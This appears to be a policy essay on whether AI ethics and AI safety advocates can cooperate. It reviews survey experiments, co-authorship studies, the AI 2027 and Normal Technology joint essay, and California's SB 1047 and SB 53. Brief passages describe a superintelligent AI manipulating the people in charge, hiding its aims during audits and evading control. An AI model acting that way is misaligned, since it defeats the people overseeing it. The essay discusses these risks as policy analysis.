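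In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from statements in the press. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

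They find most of this unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is the simpler explanation and could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives have long influenced policy in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down their dangers. On framing, the paper cites a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. The complaint is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could well encourage vague talk about distant danger while suppressing specific warnings about its own products, which is roughly what Bender suspects. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party.

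The best direct test of public opinion is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

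Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. For the distraction argument, the important question is what the same headlines did to people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group:

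| Rating of present harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted for it. After the adjustment, only the increase of 0.18 is clearly significant. The drop of 0.42, the one result that favours the distraction argument, narrowly misses the usual threshold (adjusted p = 0.051). It did not reappear in the third study, which was the largest, with 4,800 people. A true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale looks unlikely, based on a calculation from that study's figures. Each person rated only one statement of each kind in the second study but all of the statements in the third,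 which may explain some of the difference in results.

People in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read. Häggström describes an earlier experiment by Friedrich in which reading about AI safety raised support for dealing with ethics problems. These results give little support to the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary people stop caring about discrimination. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

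### What an opinion experiment can't show

A survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but foundations and committees have to divide limited money and time between them. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, while politicians and funders have seen years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

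Government actions offer some evidence about legislators' agendas. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. The United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit did emphasize extinction, which Swoboda and colleagues explain by saying that international meetings naturally take up global dangers. A House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers.

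In these examples, governments kept legislating about present harms while people were talking about extinction, but we can't tell what would have happened without that talk. Even a vetoed bill takes months of staff time, and nobody knows which bill those staff would have written instead.

The evidence on funding has the same weakness. Häggström reports that AI ethics seems to have had a substantial net gain in attention and resources in the months after the open letters of spring 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues note that ethics organisations kept receiving money. But ChatGPT had made funders more interested in AI generally, so ethics groups could have gained money and still received less than they would have without the competition. To find out, someone would have to ask the foundations how they chose between applications.

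Expert time is even harder to measure. The closest evidence is a survey of experts' concerns, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 specialists each chose from a list of 24 the three AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralization of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), loss of a shared reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Their concerns are spread across both outlooks, and extinction clearly does not dominate them. But experts' concerns may not match how they spend their time, since a person can worry about disinformation and still work on dangerous capabilities because that is where the jobs are.

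Different concerns about AI certainly compete for resources in some cases. Swoboda and colleagues accept that a person worried about bias may want a developer to spend its effort on cleaning its training data, which a person worried about loss of control may consider useless. An auditor with 200 hours to examine a model must also choose between these concerns. It therefore makes sense to ask about distraction when somebody is dividing up a budget or a work plan, and to ask for a guaranteed share. But the risk of distraction is a weak general reason to avoid anyone who mentions extinction.

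### Refusing because shared measures are too weak

The other refusal comes from people who take the risk of extinction most seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They and other campaigners want governments to halt development. To someone who accepts this premise, most shared measures seem to leave the main danger in place.

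Their case is compatible with concern about present harms. In ordinary regulation, people learn from accidents, but Swoboda and colleagues observe that humanity probably gets only one chance if superintelligence is dangerous in this way. They also doubt that people could count on stopping such a system after building it, because it could manipulate the people in charge and find resources without them. The important decision is therefore whether to build it.

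Transparency rules and audits mostly produce information, which prevents a catastrophe only if somebody is ready to act on it by stopping a company. If a system that nobody should have built hides its aims during tests, the company might advertise a clean audit.

Negotiating an agreement makes this worse. Some measures would require large sacrifices that make sense only if the danger of extinction is real, and anyone who thinks that danger is hype will veto them. So when each side strikes out what it can't accept, the list loses exactly the measures that might have prevented extinction, and the ones that remain require little sacrifice. Legislators may then pass those and feel that they have dealt with AI.

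That last step resembles the distraction argument. Bender and Hanna fear that talk of extinction uses up the attention that present harms need, and campaigners for a halt fear that mild laws use up the political will that a strong law needs. Both groups assume that the supply of attention or political will is fixed. A mild law might equally make a stronger one easier to pass, by creating an agency with inspectors, a legal definition of the most capable models and a public record of alarming incidents. A halt would need all of these, because a government can't stop training runs that it doesn't know about. There is no good general evidence about which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies with the law.

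A shared measure may not have to be mild, either. In the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific purpose, but that nobody can properly test an undefined one like "AGI" for safety. They ask why building it is an unquestioned goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also want companies to stop trying to build it. The two pairs disagree about almost everything else, including whether such a machine is a realistic prospect. But a rule against deploying systems that nobody can test would be strict, and it would follow from either argument.

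The objection holds only if the danger is close. If the danger is ten years away, campaigners can accept a weak law now and strengthen it after the first scandal, but a law that takes two years to come into force won't help them if the danger is one year away, whatever the law might have led to later.

### Can either side win without the other?

Refusing to cooperate makes more sense for a group that can get what it wants alone. People who want drastic action to prevent extinction would need a lot of public pressure to succeed alone, and the best available test of their message had discouraging results.

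In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Having to choose prevented participants from rating every message highly.

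Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well, with the least variation between wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mostly among older people and Trump voters. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second worst in most groups, although they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers are campaigners who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilize the public to demand rules on AI risk, including the risk of extinction. They say warnings of extinction moved them, so they had no obvious wish to see those warnings fail. But they had already decided that campaigns should talk about everyday harms, and the result supports the strategy they recommend.

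The test also only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show whether the winning message would get anyone to call a representative. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The results also depend on wording. One odd message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average, and three different sentences about extinction might have done better. Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk, so Americans don't seem to reject every message about catastrophe.

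Even so, the results fit with what Hoes and Gilardi found, and they affect the bargaining. People with the near-term outlook contribute the popular issues. People with the long-term outlook need those issues more than they may like to admit, so the near-term side has a reason to ask for substantial concessions in return.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose mobilizing people around everyday worries to build demand for wider measures against AI risk. Someone who has spent a career on workers' rights could reasonably suspect that they are being recruited to another group's cause rather than treated as an ally, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "superficial co-optation". One way to find out is to ask the group concerned about AI risk to put money and staff into a bill on jobs or children that contains nothing about extinction.

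### When each choice is reasonable

A group can use different modes for different purposes, such as fighting one bill, ignoring another and helping to write a third. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that each mode may suit some contexts.

Confrontation is reasonable when a particular measure would do harm and the critic can show how. An audit scheme that let companies choose their own auditors and advertise the results would justify confrontation, no matter how many allies supported it. Confrontation also does less damage to a group that doesn't need the other side's votes. It was probably a mistake if the measure falls, nothing better replaces it, and industry lobbyists turn out to have been quoting the critics. Another bad sign is that the critics describe their opponents' views in terms the opponents wouldn't recognise.

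A lawyer suing an employer over software that shortchanges workers doesn't need an opinion about superintelligence, and a mathematician studying how neural networks store information can ignore employment law. Each can stay out of the other's field until a legislature takes up a bill that covers their work. They have waited too long if the law passes with definitions that don't fit their cases, or if they have spent two years inventing a method the other field had already published.

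Coexistence works best when a deadline is close and the law divides cleanly, for example into a chapter on hiring and a chapter on dangerous capabilities. Each chapter should have its own budget, and each side should be content to see the other's chapter pass. Trouble appears in spending decisions before it appears in what people say in public. For example, one chapter may get all the inspectors, or a partner who often mentions discrimination in public may say nothing when the discrimination tests are cut.

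Some measures, such as a single reporting form or a single definition of a serious incident, can't be divided because they have to work for everybody, so the two sides have little choice but to seek agreement. They need time, a specific problem and people who will say early what they would refuse to sign. If each draft is vaguer than the last, or a year of workshops produces no text, they would have done better to divide the work or go their separate ways. They should also worry if companies welcome the result but change nothing.

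Refusing a measure because it is too weak is reasonable when both the danger is near and the weak law would pass instead of a stronger one that had a real chance. The second condition is easier to check. If no legislator has offered to sponsor the stronger law, the weak one isn't displacing anything. If the weak law passes and legislators cite it as their reason for rejecting stronger measures, those who opposed it can claim to have been right. If they block it and support for the stronger law doesn't grow, they were wrong, and people who expect the danger in 2027 may not have another legislative session to try again.

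## Finding measures that both outlooks support

Two groups that want to cooperate can start looking for a measure to support by reading what each side publishes and finding proposals that appear in both literatures. Two teams of researchers have compared the literatures on a large scale. Their results help much more with choosing a subject than with choosing a specific rule.

### Where the two literatures meet

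In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to discard papers that weren't about either field. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, about 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. Among the co-authors of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field.

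That percentage is less dramatic than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have a co-author who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would count towards both labels. So every collaboration between the camps must include somebody whose work mixes the two subjects but whom Roytburg and Miller still placed on one side. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists.

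The abstract also attributes more than 85% of the connections between the camps to 5% of papers, but the results table covers authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety researchers and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everybody in this network, however it is divided into camps.

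There seems to be a real but modest gap between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher picked at random have a 16.9% chance of being within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The chance is 23.6% for two safety researchers and only 15% for two ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

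Roytburg and Miller counted only conference papers, which leaves out the preprints and company reports where a lot of AI safety work appears. Co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work without meeting. The keywords can also separate people who study the same thing, since "algorithmic audit" is on the ethics list and "AI auditing for safety" is on the safety list.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who described the four modes of dealing with the other side, compared the contents of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 AI safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field.

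They found that the fields overlap on three subjects that matter for policy:

- Transparency. Both fields want to know where training data comes from. Ethics researchers want to hold companies accountable for what they took, while safety researchers want to know what a model has memorised and what it might be able to do.
- Evaluation. Both complain that tests of AI systems often fail to measure what they claim to measure. Ethics researchers worry more about unfair outcomes, and safety researchers about misuse and uncontrollable capabilities.
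- Governance. Both think countries coordinate too little. Ethics researchers mainly want to establish who is liable for harm, and safety researchers want systems to stay reliable throughout their use.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then took the 163 papers that weren't disengaged and sorted their contents into 15 themes. The most common theme, that claims about safety need better evidence, appeared in about three quarters of the papers from each field. Openness, meaning how freely developers should release research and models, was the only theme whose share differed significantly between the modes. Many papers treat openness as a question of misuse, and some of the bridging papers also discuss who controls AI and who can afford it.

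The percentages measure how often papers discuss a theme, and with only 163 papers, 32 of them in the smallest group, a statistical test will detect only large differences. The results therefore don't show that everyone agrees about the other 14 themes.

One of their smaller findings is that 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety discuss public oversight, including audits and incident reports. Among AI ethics papers, only one of the 21 bridging papers does, compared with seven of the 26 confrontational ones. A coalition organiser who wants an ethics researcher with views on oversight may therefore have to invite one of AI safety's critics.

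The study depends heavily on judgement. A language model scored the papers, and the two researchers checked 272 of them. Their agreement started at 0.48 for one score and 0.38 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their answers. One researcher did all the labelling behind the overlaps in subject matter, and nobody checked it independently. The researchers also assumed two camps from the start and left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer field that tries to combine them, so they may have made the division look sharper than it is.

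Even a perfect study of this kind would only find subjects that both outlooks share. One researcher can call for transparent training data to protect artists, and another to detect dangerous knowledge. The artists need a list of works, which may be useless for judging whether a model can help make a weapon.

### How two rival forecasts led to one list

A much smaller group did go from agreeing on subjects to agreeing on policies. In April 2025, two widely read accounts of AI's future came out within two weeks of each other. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, described a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both changed society enormously.

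Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated their argument five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They wrote that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a lot has to happen between a laboratory breakthrough and its effects on society. That gives institutions many chances to step in. *AI 2027* predicts that self-improving AI will get past those institutions.

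Narayanan and Kapoor argue with the *AI 2027* authors mostly about how fast AI will change the world, and much less about whose suffering should come first or whether AI safety has a harmful ideology. Their dispute therefore isn't quite the one between the near-term and long-term outlooks, though Narayanan and Kapoor do take many of the near-term concerns seriously and include entrenched discrimination, job losses and mass surveillance in their list of large-scale risks. None of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors took part in what followed, and it would be a stretch to assume they would have signed the result.

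The two teams first argued in public. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including the claim that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals. It compares controlling AI to computer security, where good passwords will stop an ordinary criminal, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state must also make sure its own agents are loyal. Still, the group called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", and noted that both teams wanted transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

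Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reply mostly didn't address their arguments, and they declined to answer it point by point. They preferred moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten within a year. People can clear up misunderstandings immediately when talking, and they are more willing to ask stupid questions if they know the conversation will be edited before publication.

In July 2025 Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre on technology and security, with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft based on his conversations with both teams, and the others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025)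 published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The two teams didn't look for a halfway position. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that each account is a coherent view of how technology affects society, so mixing parts of both could produce something inconsistent. They thought common ground on policy mattered more than agreement on beliefs. This is close to Sunstein's advice to judges, although the two teams also wrote down where their beliefs matched and conflicted, and Sunstein's judges usually avoid doing that.

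### What they agreed on and why

The essay has eleven points, five about what AI is likely to do and six mostly about what people should do in response. The main policies are:

- Developers of the most capable systems have to disclose their safety measures and should publish detailed reports on why they think their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors examine these systems during training and when it ends.
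- Whistleblowers get stronger protection, and independent researchers can test systems without fear of legal trouble.
- Governments hire people who understand the technology and can follow what companies are doing.
- Nobody gives today's AI autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Governments watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret, and information about capabilities and safety incidents reaches the public quickly.

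They also supported more research on alignment, which means training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations, and they agreed that it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy. For several of these points, the two teams gave different reasons or attached different conditions:

| Point of agreement | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alignment research | It helps, but people have other ways to control AI | Other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman |
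| Keep AI from running critical systems | Controlling AI will remain a job for people | Handing over control might make sense later, after rigorous proof that the AI is trustworthy |
| Prevent secret leaps in capability | Secrecy obstructs oversight even if progress is gradual | Automated research could set off an explosion of capabilities |

The authors gave up very little to reach this agreement, since none of them had to drop a policy they wanted or spend from a budget. The broad wording also leaves the hardest questions open, such as which developers the rules cover, who reads the reports and what happens after a bad audit. That is fine in an essay, but Stix and Maas's warning about vagueness would apply to a law written this way. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expected even the relatively easy measures to be a huge challenge in practice.

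### Which policies depended on the forecasts

Events have overtaken some of the joint predictions. These included that in early 2029 the world would still look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that, within about a year, Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpoge's involvement could mean the AI wasn't independent, but if the forecast already needs that defence in 2026, it is unlikely to hold until 2029.

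The essay also predicted that automating one part of AI research would speed up the whole only modestly, because some other part would hold it back. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate plausible, and the increase began around October 2025, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If METR is right, the prediction was already proving wrong when the essay came out.

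Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have changed their forecasts twice. In the joint essay, they gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, later than the dates they had given that April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that replaces software engineers from late 2029 up to mid-2028. By November 2026, in a passage that Zvi quotes, the group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

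Other shared forecasts have held up better. Both sides expected AI to do very well on most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, while still sometimes failing at errands like booking a flight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks and popular forecasts imply. Naam also finds that the gap between forecasts and reality grew between June and October 2026.

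So Narayanan and Kapoor have had some reason to stand by their view, and Narayanan was still defending it in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). They conceded in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.

Some of the policies depended on these forecasts much more than others. Disclosure, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government hardly depended on them. Kapoor and colleagues thought that transparency about AI development was useful even if AI never reaches human level. A government that is wrong about when AI will reach that level still needs to know what companies are building, and it needs to know sooner if the date is closer. Independent audits remain useful for the same reason.

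The agreement to keep AI away from critical systems depends on how well people can verify that an AI system is safe, not on when AI reaches a given level of ability. But it was easier to reach when AI seemed incompetent, because nobody wants to hand a power grid to a system that might book a flight to London when asked for Paris. Once AI can prove famous theorems, more people will be tempted, and the agreement will have to rest on the less intuitive point that a brilliant system can still be untrustworthy. It has attracted at least one supporter who disagrees with the AI Futures Project about a lot else. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that fear of self-improving AI has become extreme and oversimplified, but he still supports laws to make sure that humans keep practical control over AI development.

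The point about spreading AI through the economy depended most on the forecasts. It fits the shared belief that AI will remain a normal technology until it reaches roughly human level, which the authors didn't expect before 2029. Someone who now expects that level in 2027 or 2028 can still support hospitals adopting older, well-understood systems, but has much less reason to welcome the rapid spread of the newest autonomous agents. A rule to encourage adoption would now have to specify the kind of system it covers, which the essay didn't need to do.

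Secret leaps in capability were hypothetical in 2025, but Anthropic has since provided something close to a test case. The company redacted parts of METR's report, but it also let METR investigate and told prospective investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The essay called for information about capability trends to reach the public quickly and didn't mention trade secrets, so both Anthropic and its critics could claim to be following it.

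The forecasts may have mattered most in keeping a pause off the list. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* authors thought they probably had at least four years, and a list of transparency measures was a sensible way to use them. By August 2026 AI Futures Project had published proposals for slowing the most advanced American developers, and in November it called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor have gone the other way. In a May 2026 essay listed in *at a glance*, an index of their essays, they ask whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention and urge readers not to skip the hard work of ordinary governance. The *AI 2027* authors have no obvious reason to withdraw support from the audits and disclosures, but they no longer think these are nearly enough.

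### How to test a possible measure

Someone drafting a law would want to find weak points like these in advance. The essay did part of this work by stating its reasons. The full procedure has four steps.

1. Write down each side's reason. It should state who could be hurt, how it would happen and how the measure would help. Someone from that side should correct the text until they would be willing to sign it, as the two teams did with Carlini's draft.
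2. Work out which provisions each reason requires. A drafter has to decide which companies a rule covers, which events, who sees the information, how soon and what happens next. For each decision, note what the reason requires, what it merely allows and what it rules out.
3. Compare the two sets of notes. A provision can go in if one side needs it and the other can live with it. If one side needs something that the other can't accept, look for another version that gives both what their reasons require.
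4. Name the fact that would end each side's support. It has to be something people could actually observe, such as the share of reports that a regulator publishes.

The two sides agree about secret leaps in capability for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to adapt to AI as its effects appear, so officials need regular public evidence of what AI can do in real work. *AI 2027* warns that a company could lose control of a system before outsiders know it exists, so officials need early notice of unreleased systems. One rule could contain both provisions. Narayanan and Kapoor might lose interest in the early notices if several years of evidence showed that faster research inside companies had little effect outside them, and *AI 2027*'s case for the notices might weaken if systems started to improve too quickly for officials to act on them.

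This example also suggests looking for shared measures where the two sides disagree about a fact. Both may support a rule that would reveal it, since each expects to be proved right. In the joint essay, the two sides said they were continuing to work together on ways to tell which of their two futures was arriving. The reaction to METR's study was similar. A sceptic complained that the published report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is very worried about AI, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones. They would probably disagree about what to do with that evidence, but they could both support a rule requiring companies to release it.

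The procedure can go wrong in the first step, because people don't always give their real reasons. A company may ask for confidentiality to protect public safety when it mainly wants to avoid embarrassment. Negotiators can test for this by offering a provision that satisfies the stated reason but not the suspected one. If the company says it is worried about publishing instructions for a weapon, they can offer to keep the instructions secret and publish everything else. A company that still objects probably has another reason.

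### An invented example: reporting serious incidents

Suppose a legislature wants companies to report serious incidents involving their AI systems. The rule below and its numbers are invented, and the rule is much simpler than any real reporting law.

The near-term side supports the rule because people often don't know an AI system has harmed them, so they can't complain, sue or warn anyone else. To address this, the rule has to cover ordinary harms, such as software that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, and the reports have to be public. The long-term side supports it because catastrophes often have warning signs, and a regulator who hears about one incident may be able to prevent a worse one. For this, companies have to give the regulator full technical details, some of which have to stay unpublished because a report on how someone got an AI system to help with a weapon could teach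 others to do the same.

These reasons conflict less than they first appear to. Someone who has lost their benefits needs to know that the software made mistakes, but doesn't need to know how to get past a model's safeguards. And a regulator can watch for catastrophes while the public reads about benefits software. The drafter therefore writes a third version and asks each side to rate all three from 0 to 10, where 0 is as good as having no rule:

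| Version | Incidents covered | Who sees the reports | Near-term value | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophes only | The regulator, in private | 1 | 7 |
| B | All serious harms | The public | 8 | 2 |
| C | All serious harms | The public, except for dangerous details | 6 | 6 |

Each side should compare these values with what it could expect without a deal. Suppose that without a deal, the legislature is equally likely to pass A, pass B or do nothing. The near-term side can then expect (1 + 8 + 0) / 3 = 3, and the long-term side can expect (7 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 3. The near-term side will reject A, which is worth only 1 to it, and the long-term side will reject B, which is worth only 2 to it, but both will accept C.

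C is neither side's favourite, so a drafter who asked each side only what it wanted most would have heard A and B and might have given up. The test also doesn't require the two sides to measure value in the same way, because each compares its own numbers with its own alternative. Nobody has to decide whether a 6 for one side is worth as much as a 6 for the other. For the same reason, the drafter couldn't determine whether a deal is possible by adding the two columns.

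The numbers can also help with the fourth step. The near-term side's main worry about C will be that companies label everything dangerous and publish almost nothing. Suppose C would then be worth only 1 to them. If the chance of this is *p*, C is worth 6(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 6 − 5*p*, which falls below 3 when *p* is greater than 0.6. So they should sign if they think the chance is below 60%. The drafter can make this abuse less likely by letting the regulator decide what counts as dangerous, and can require the regulator to publish the share of reports it withholds so that the near-term side knows when to withdraw.

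The long-term side would watch for different facts. It might withdraw if a published report helped someone repeat an attack. It might also rate C much lower than 6 if AI began advancing so fast that a catastrophe could follow the first warning within days, leaving the regulator no time to respond.

A deal can also fail because one side gets a better alternative, even if the rule and the technology stay the same. Suppose a national security agency offers to introduce private reporting of catastrophes by itself, which would give the long-term side 7 without any deal. That side would now reject C, which is worth only 6 to it, and B, which is worth even less. A would match the agency's offer, but the near-term side still prefers its own alternative to A, so no version passes.

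The near-term side could improve C for its partners, for example by adding near misses to the incidents that companies must report. It has some room to do this, since C is worth 3 points more to it than no deal. But it should first ask how likely the agency is to keep its promise. If the chance is *q*, and the long-term side falls back to 3 when the agency fails, the offer is worth 7*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 4*q*. That is more than 6 only if *q* is above 0.75. A long-term side that thinks the agency has an even chance of keeping its promise should value the offer at 5 and sign C as it stands.

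## Writing transparency and incident-reporting rules

Disclosure rules are usually the easiest measures for people of both outlooks to support. A legislator can vote to make a company publish its safety plans whether she expects them to reveal a looming catastrophe or ordinary negligence, whereas to vote for discrimination tests she has to believe that discrimination is worth testing for. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* makes roughly this argument, saying that people disagree about whether AI could be catastrophic and that disclosure would help policymakers find out whether they need more rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandated transparency "the right starting point."

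The disagreement over reasons returns when someone has to write the rule. A drafter has to decide who must disclose what, who gets to see it, which incidents count and how fast companies must report them. Each of these questions is hard to answer without some idea of what might go wrong.

### Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the policy analyst Dean Ball disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. About two weeks after the veto they published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They still disagreed about the bill. But they both thought that AI's next decade was very uncertain, and that the people who knew most about it worked at a few companies that now rarely published their research. An ill-informed public might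 pass harmful laws, or do nothing when it needed to act. They called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation and proposed four measures:

- Capabilities. A company tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one. It doesn't have to explain how it achieved this, and a government institute could announce the news without naming the company.
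- Goals. A company publishes the documents that describe how it wants its models to behave, so that users can tell intended behaviour from a fault.
- Safety cases. A company publishes its reasons for thinking that its models won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions if necessary. No regulator has to approve them.
- Whistleblowers. The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks. Kokotajlo and Ball thought SB 1047's text on this was close to ideal.

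A year later, Kokotajlo endorsed similar measures in his joint essay with Kapoor and colleagues. But the 2024 proposal does not cover the sources of training data, the people who label it, or the people an AI system makes decisions about. "Stochastic Parrots" would probably have asked for those disclosures first.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, by state Senator Scott Wiener, would have required far more than disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and created a state board to oversee these requirements.

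Newsom's veto message objected to the bill on several grounds. He wrote that smaller models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that any rules should rest on evidence. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. People with the near-term outlook often make the same complaint about laws on catastrophic risk.

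Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state "trust but verify". They pointed to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) describes how Wiener rebuilt another of his bills, SB 53, around their advice. That July the Assembly committee added stricter provisions, but several were removed before Newsom signed the bill in September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

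| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, July 2025 version | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable steps to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and carry it out | Publish a safety plan and carry it out |
| Financial threshold | Model cost over $100 million | Annual revenue over $100 million | Annual revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties |
| Outside audits | Required | Required yearly from 2030 | Not required |
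| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Company must say whether it has it | Not required |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million, $10 million for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept versions of the safety plan, the whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute. But it mostly requires a company to explain how it manages risks, without requiring it to meet any particular safety standard. That change made the bill much easier to support, but it is also the main reason to doubt how much the law can do.

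### Who has to disclose, and what

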